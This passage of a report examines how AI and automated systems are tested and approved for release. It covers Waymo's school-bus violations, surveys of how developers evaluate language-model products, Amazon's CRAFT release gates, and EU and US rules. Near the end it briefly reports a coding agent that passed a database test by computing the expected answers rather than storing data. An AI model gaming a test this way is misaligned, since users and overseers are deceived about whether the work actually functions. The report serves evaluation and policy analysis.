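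This is a clear example of Sculley and colleagues' principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier versions, so their good results did not reveal the risk. Waymo hasn't published the August release's score for obeying traffic law, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests lacked the relevant scenario or its leaders accepted a weak result.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring, before the regulator opened its investigation. Engineers then noticed that violations were increasing and traced the cause. But the update wasn't finished until eight weeks after the first case, and the cars kept encountering school buses during that time.

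The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the company refused and at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students. On November 24, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask about a pause, a fix and a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall that followed changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo had already updated them all.

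A pause might have led to more injuries, which is an argument for refusing one. If it had shifted 100,000 miles of driving a week to average human drivers, Waymo's Austin figures imply about one extra injury crash a month, while the cars' violations of the school-bus law, about three every two weeks, had hurt nobody. But people might have cancelled some of those trips, and a short pause during the update would have kept most of the benefit of running the service. A year later, Waymo did restrict its service over a different fault, taking its cars off freeways after 11 had entered closed lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

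### A low injury rate and a broken rule

Waymo responded to parents' complaints about school buses by citing its average injury rate. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a spokesperson saying its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers. That figure may be right, but it tells us almost nothing about how the cars behave around school buses. Stopped buses account for a tiny share of any car's driving, and passing one illegally seldom injures anybody, so the injury rate would hardly change even if the cars passed every stopped bus.

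The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that passing stopped school buses is safe. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo, and none of its cars had hit a child at a bus. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, the share of violations that cause an injury could still be as high as about 11%. The law requires drivers to stop because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a person nor a camera can see them.

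Human drivers pass school buses too, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Comparing the rates helps estimate risk, but the faults differ. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket affects only the driver who receives it, while a software fault affects every car running the release until engineers correct it, though a good correction also reaches every car.

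Favarò and colleagues had already argued that a developer needs both averages and evidence about behaviour in particular situations, so Waymo's written criteria covered the problem. A stricter version could list a few rules, such as stopping for school buses, and set a maximum violation rate for each. The developer would have to meet every one of these limits before release, however good the other results were.

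### Whether the fix worked

Waymo believed that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But by December 12, officials in Austin had identified at least three violations since the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported, and School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January.

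The Austin counts suggest that the update reduced violations but did not end them. There were 19 violations in the 13 weeks before the update was complete and about six in the next 16 weeks, roughly three of which were school holidays. If the cars met the same number of buses in each school week, a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This fits Waymo's claim of a "material improvement".

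The national picture looks worse. When NHTSA opened its new inquiry in November 2026, it said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles involved at 2,895. NHTSA's count doesn't necessarily show that the update made things worse, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet may have driven more. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but somebody has to record and report a violation before a citation can be issued.

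Waymo hasn't published how many stopped school buses its cars meet, which is needed to calculate how often they commit violations. NHTSA asked for the number in December 2025. If the Austin cars met 1,000 a week, the 19 violations would be about 1 in 700 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had made violations at least ten times rarer, Waymo would then need about 21,000 encounters without a violation, which would take 21 school weeks.

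No company should wait that long to install a promising fix, but it can describe the fix as provisional until it has the evidence. Waymo did something similar in May 2026, when it recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls the first update an "interim remedy". Waymo could also have gathered evidence about the school bus update faster by testing it away from traffic, on parked buses with different lights and stop arms. It collected data on the district's buses in December, after it had finished the update.

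### The remote worker's answer

The violation on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

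The car then sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it. There was no crash.

After the November fix, the software no longer drove on when it classified the car as blocking the bus. The fix couldn't prevent this violation because the software had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. A test of the software alone might have counted the encounter as a success.

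In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo six weeks earlier, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked what part remote workers played around school buses. Waymo's criteria also cover remote assistance, under system safety and several other process criteria. But Favarò and colleagues assign the traffic law criterion only to driving behaviour, so it is unclear whether Waymo tests the car and the remote worker together on traffic law before a release.

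Waymo responds to general criticism of remote assistance by citing an independent audit that found its programme follows industry best practice. An audit of procedures doesn't show how often workers give wrong answers. If the cars request help at one in ten stopped buses, and workers wrongly clear them to go in 1% of those cases, the cars will illegally pass one stopped bus in 1,000 even if the driving software never makes a mistake.

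By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the January violation, and NHTSA's inquiry into the later incidents was still open in November. The number of other incidents that involved a remote worker isn't yet public. Waymo could measure the workers' error rate by mixing recorded bus scenes with known answers into their normal queue. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would show that they make this mistake less than once per 1,000 answers. Waymo could also have the car stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. The car would then sometimes block traffic because of a false detection, which would count against it under the criterion on impeded progress.

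## What teams report doing, and what the law requires

Few companies write down release criteria as detailed as Waymo's. In surveys and interviews, people who build products on language models say they rely heavily on their own judgement, and some have no explicit criteria. European law will soon require more from some of these developers, but it mostly lets them decide how good a product must be.

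### How engineers released models in 2022

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems for uses including chatbots, driverless cars and advertising. Ten described staged rollouts. One engineer said getting a change through every stage could take months, so the team tried to discard weak ideas early. Another used shadow runs to persuade managers that a change was worth releasing.

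Companies approved releases in different ways. One released a model to everyone if it won significantly more subscriptions in a test. At another, engineers working on high-revenue models needed approval from across the organization. At a third, every engineer on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation code, so two people could reach different verdicts on the same candidate. None of the 18 had a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. One team started a new training run whenever the last one finished.

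The researchers found these engineers through their own contacts and open calls in online groups, and chose only people whose models were in use. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later paper from the same group, reports that the main themes were clear by the 16th interview. The interviews are therefore a good guide to what such engineers do, but with only 18 people, they can't show how common each practice is.

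### People still do most of the judging

Products built on language models are harder to score. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who make them. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether its answers felt right. One, who was building a writing assistant, scored each answer out of ten in a spreadsheet but still described the result as "based on vibes". Thirteen used automated tests, though one called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. Some teams had plenty of results but couldn't act on them because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model.

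Large companies have similar problems. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work. Only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products. Microsoft relies heavily on A/B tests, so a company can be experienced with one kind of evidence and still lack others.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed answers from the 86 whose agents were in use or on trial. Of the 31 who answered a question about how they checked the agent's work, 74% relied on people and 52% used a language model as a grader. With so few answers, the true share relying on people could be anywhere from 57% to 86%, even if the 31 had been a random sample.

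Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen of them had no set of test tasks with expected answers and used A/B tests, feedback and monitoring instead. Teams made up for weak tests by restricting their agents. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and some of the teams interviewed let their agents read data but not change it.

That last restriction is becoming less common. In Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), 89% of respondents who use agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. The main controls were human approval and limits on what an agent may access. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, Yaron (2026) reports that informal review was still the most common way to evaluate a system.

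Many teams record what their agents do without testing them. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of respondents said their organizations recorded their agents' actions, but only 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% evaluated live behaviour. Among those with agents already in use, about 23% ran no evaluations. These records help engineers explain a failure afterwards, but they can prevent a bad release only if somebody examines them first.

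Start-ups may have even less evidence to rely on. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had structured test data with automated evaluation. Seven companies reported high confidence that each new version was better, 17 reported low confidence and two reported none. The question didn't apply to the remaining company, which wasn't yet updating its product often.

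Passing a test also gives teams limited assurance. Machine Learning Times reports research by the news site VentureBeat in which half of organizations had released an agent or language-model feature in the past year that passed internal evaluations and then failed customers. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on automated results alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Such a large drop in a month may be due as much to a different mix of respondents as to changed views.

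| Survey | Who answered | How the researchers found them | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 practitioners, early 2025 | Professional contacts, social media and conferences | Interest in evaluation |
| Pan and colleagues | 86 people with deployed agents and 20 teams, 2025 | Events, an online course and professional contacts | Successful projects, mostly in the Americas for the interviews |
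| LangChain | 1,340 people, late 2025 | A public survey | The company sells evaluation tools, and 63% of respondents work in technology |
| Lu and colleagues | 27 companies, winter 2025–26 | Invitations to 50 companies tied to one start-up accelerator | Young companies, surveyed by researchers promoting an evaluation method |
| Amplify Partners | 1,048 people, 2026 | A survey run with two software companies, Notion and Vercel | Enthusiasts, 97% of whom reported benefits from AI |
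| VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* | 157 people in its June 2026 evaluation survey | Volunteers from organizations with at least 100 employees | People interested enough in AI agents to respond |

These biases could make gaps in testing look smaller or larger than they are. People who answer surveys about agents probably test more than those who don't, but some of the companies running the surveys sell evaluation tools and gain if customers believe that testing is inadequate. The percentages are too uncertain to rank practices with similar results. The broad finding that people do much of the judging is better supported, because it appears in both interviews and surveys, with different sponsors.

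### The release gates for CRAFT

Companies seldom publish the rules they use to approve a release. Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, give a partial example from Amazon. CRAFT is an agent that answers questions about advertising campaigns by writing and running code. Before giving it to more of its intended users, the team considers four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the team measures | Response to a bad result |
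|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | Whether the code runs, finds the requested figures and leads to a faithful answer | Block the release |
| Reliable interaction | Whether repeated runs agree and the agent remembers earlier instructions | Review the grading, examples or training |
| Valid use of tools | Whether the agent calls the right tools without searching repeatedly for the same information | Block for failed execution, review for excessive searching |
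| General ability | Whether mathematics, science and instruction-following have got worse | No specific response published |

Separating these measures helps catch errors that a test of whether the code runs would miss. For example, an advertiser might ask about sales in France and then say "now compare that with last year". The agent might run working code that compares worldwide sales, because it didn't carry over the restriction to France.

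Amazon's results show the same danger. After the first stage of training, CRAFT's overall score was 2.6 percentage points higher than the baseline system's, but its consistency across repeated runs was 1.4 points lower. A rule based only on the overall score would have favoured this version. After the second stage, both measures were above the baseline, the overall score by 9.6 points and consistency by 4.1 points.

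Kolekar and colleagues don't publish absolute scores or thresholds, so an improvement of 9.6 points could be a rise from 50% to 59.6% or from 85% to 94.6%. They also don't specify how many wrong answers would block a release, and a release rule needs such a limit because no agent of this kind is always right. The gates show what Amazon considers, but an outsider couldn't use them to predict whether it would release a product. The team had also tested CRAFT only before launch, on controlled data.

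### What the EU requires before a high-risk system goes on sale

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses. These include screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and performing safety functions in products such as medical devices. The online shop's assistant would normally fall outside this group, though the shop must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

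The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 to delay them. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. A system already on sale by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

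Before a company sells a program that screens job applications, it must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, and make sure that people can oversee it. It must also test the program against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The company can carry out this conformity assessment itself, but some biometric systems and many medical devices need an outside assessor.

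The Act doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Lu and colleagues' benchmark includes a task in which an agent must choose six of 24 applicants for interview. The agent passes if its F1 score is at least 0.6, so if the recruiters' own list also has six names, it needs to match four of them. A company could set that threshold before testing, and an agent that met it could still reject a third of the people the company's recruiters would have interviewed. The company would have to justify the threshold as appropriate, and a regulator could disagree.

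The company may also want to test the program on real applicants before selling it. The Act allows this under conditions much stricter than those of an ordinary A/B test:

- **Approval:** The company submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit permission.
- **Consent:** Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
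- **Length:** The test can last six months, with one possible extension of up to six more.
- **Reversibility:** The company must be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions.

The last condition means that an employer can't let the program reject an applicant and then discover the mistake a month after filling the job. A shadow run would be easier to justify, because recruiters would make every decision without seeing the program's recommendations. These rules concern systems that aren't yet on the market, and they don't clearly require a new test plan each time a company compares two versions it has already assessed.

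### When an update needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For the hiring program, the distinction could work like this:

| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
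|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining within limits assessed at the start | No | The company planned and assessed it |
| A clearer label on a button | Normally no | It doesn't affect compliance |
| An unplanned new language model that makes the old accuracy results invalid | Yes | It affects compliance |
| Using the program to choose employees for dismissal | Yes | The purpose has changed |

The exemption for planned changes resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan. It suits a program that learns from new data in a predictable way, but is harder to use for a product built on another company's language model, because the developer may not know how the next model will differ.

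The company also has to decide whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and it often can't know without testing. Suppose a new model improves overall accuracy but rejects more applicants with gaps in their employment. The company may think the change is routine until it compares results for those applicants. A product that changes weekly therefore needs weekly tests, even if it rarely needs a new formal assessment.

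After selling a system, the company must follow a monitoring plan and collect evidence about the system's performance throughout its life. It must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, deaths within ten days, and certain widespread or infrastructure incidents within two. The Act doesn't set a complaint rate or a drop in accuracy that would require a rollback, so the company has to choose its own thresholds.

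### What the EU code asks of model developers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Extra duties apply to models that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

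The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety chapter asks developers to examine four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before release, a developer should test the model, decide which risks are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. It should also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe enough or can't find anyone qualified.

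The developer should release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the release date, it should normally send the EU's AI Office a report explaining that judgment. Under the code, the developer proposes its own risk levels, which should be defined in measurable terms, such as a model's ability to carry out part of a cyberattack. Two companies could therefore follow the code, obtain the same test results and make different release decisions.

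Under the code, a developer should also update its report if a change undermines the reasons for accepting a risk. It should normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. These rules are practical for a model that changes weekly, because a small correction doesn't need a new report. But they depend on the developer noticing when many small changes have added up to a large one.

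A report on a model is limited evidence about products that use it. Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two coding products, and it scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex. The instructions and tools around the model made a difference of about 11 points, so a company building on an approved model still needs to test its own release candidate.

### American access before release

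In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the framework has become one in practice.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers deciding whether to join a "voluntary" arrangement have good reason to consider both cases.

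The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was withholding information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public knows very little about the framework's criteria, so outsiders can't check which results would delay a model or whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

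Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the exact questions in a test for cyberattacks could help attackers and let developers train models to pass it. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the names of the risks, who makes the decision, and how a developer can appeal. The government could publish those and keep the questions private.

The 30-day period would also be hard to apply to weekly updates. If every update waited the full 30 days, four newer versions would be ready before the first reached users. If only new models counted, a developer could make large changes through updates without another review. The public information doesn't make clear which updates the 30-day period covers.

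### Fixed thresholds and changing products

| Rules | What the law or policy fixes | What it leaves open | How it treats weekly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems | A duty to set thresholds before testing, and deadlines for reporting incidents | The thresholds for performance | No new assessment for planned changes within their limits |
| EU general-purpose models and code | 10²⁵ training calculations as a trigger for extra duties | The level of risk that is acceptable | Updates to the report when its reasons no longer hold |
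| US access before release | Access for up to 30 days | The criteria for delaying a model | No clear public rule |

The EU high-risk rules would prohibit some of the practices in the surveys. Once the rules apply, a company with no explicit criteria couldn't lawfully sell a new hiring system, because it would have nothing to test against. A vibe check could still help it find problems but couldn't replace the required tests. The rules wouldn't cover many of the agents in the surveys. Customer service, the most common use in LangChain's survey, isn't normally high-risk.

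The main argument for fixed thresholds, as for deciding in advance when to withdraw a release, is that they make a bad result harder to explain away. They also make releases easier to compare and rules easier to enforce. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a company and a regulator can argue for months about what that means.

A system can meet a threshold without doing its job. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster by calculating the expected answers instead of storing data. It could do this because the test values followed a pattern. Raising the pass mark wouldn't have helped, since the program could already pass. The team needed unpredictable test values and a requirement that the database return whatever a user had stored.

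Thresholds can also become outdated. Alenezi argues that drift requires teams to update their test data and thresholds as well as the product. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies. In this framework, teams set thresholds for moving from a trial to a first product and then to a wider rollout, but treat them as provisional until they see the product in real use.

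This is a good reason to revise thresholds between releases, but not to change them after a candidate has failed. A team can set a threshold on Monday, test on Tuesday and reconsider it for the next version on Wednesday. If the team finds the threshold was badly wrong, it should explain the change and retest the candidate on new cases.

A legal threshold is harder to revise than one a provider sets itself, and it may have to cover very different products. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests interview questions could be unacceptable in one that rejects applicants. It is therefore sensible for the EU to make each provider choose a threshold beforehand, but this gives providers a reason to choose an easy one. The Act requires them to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. If they also had to publish the threshold and the test behind it, employers could see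 whether "accurate" meant matching four of six recruiters' choices or all six.
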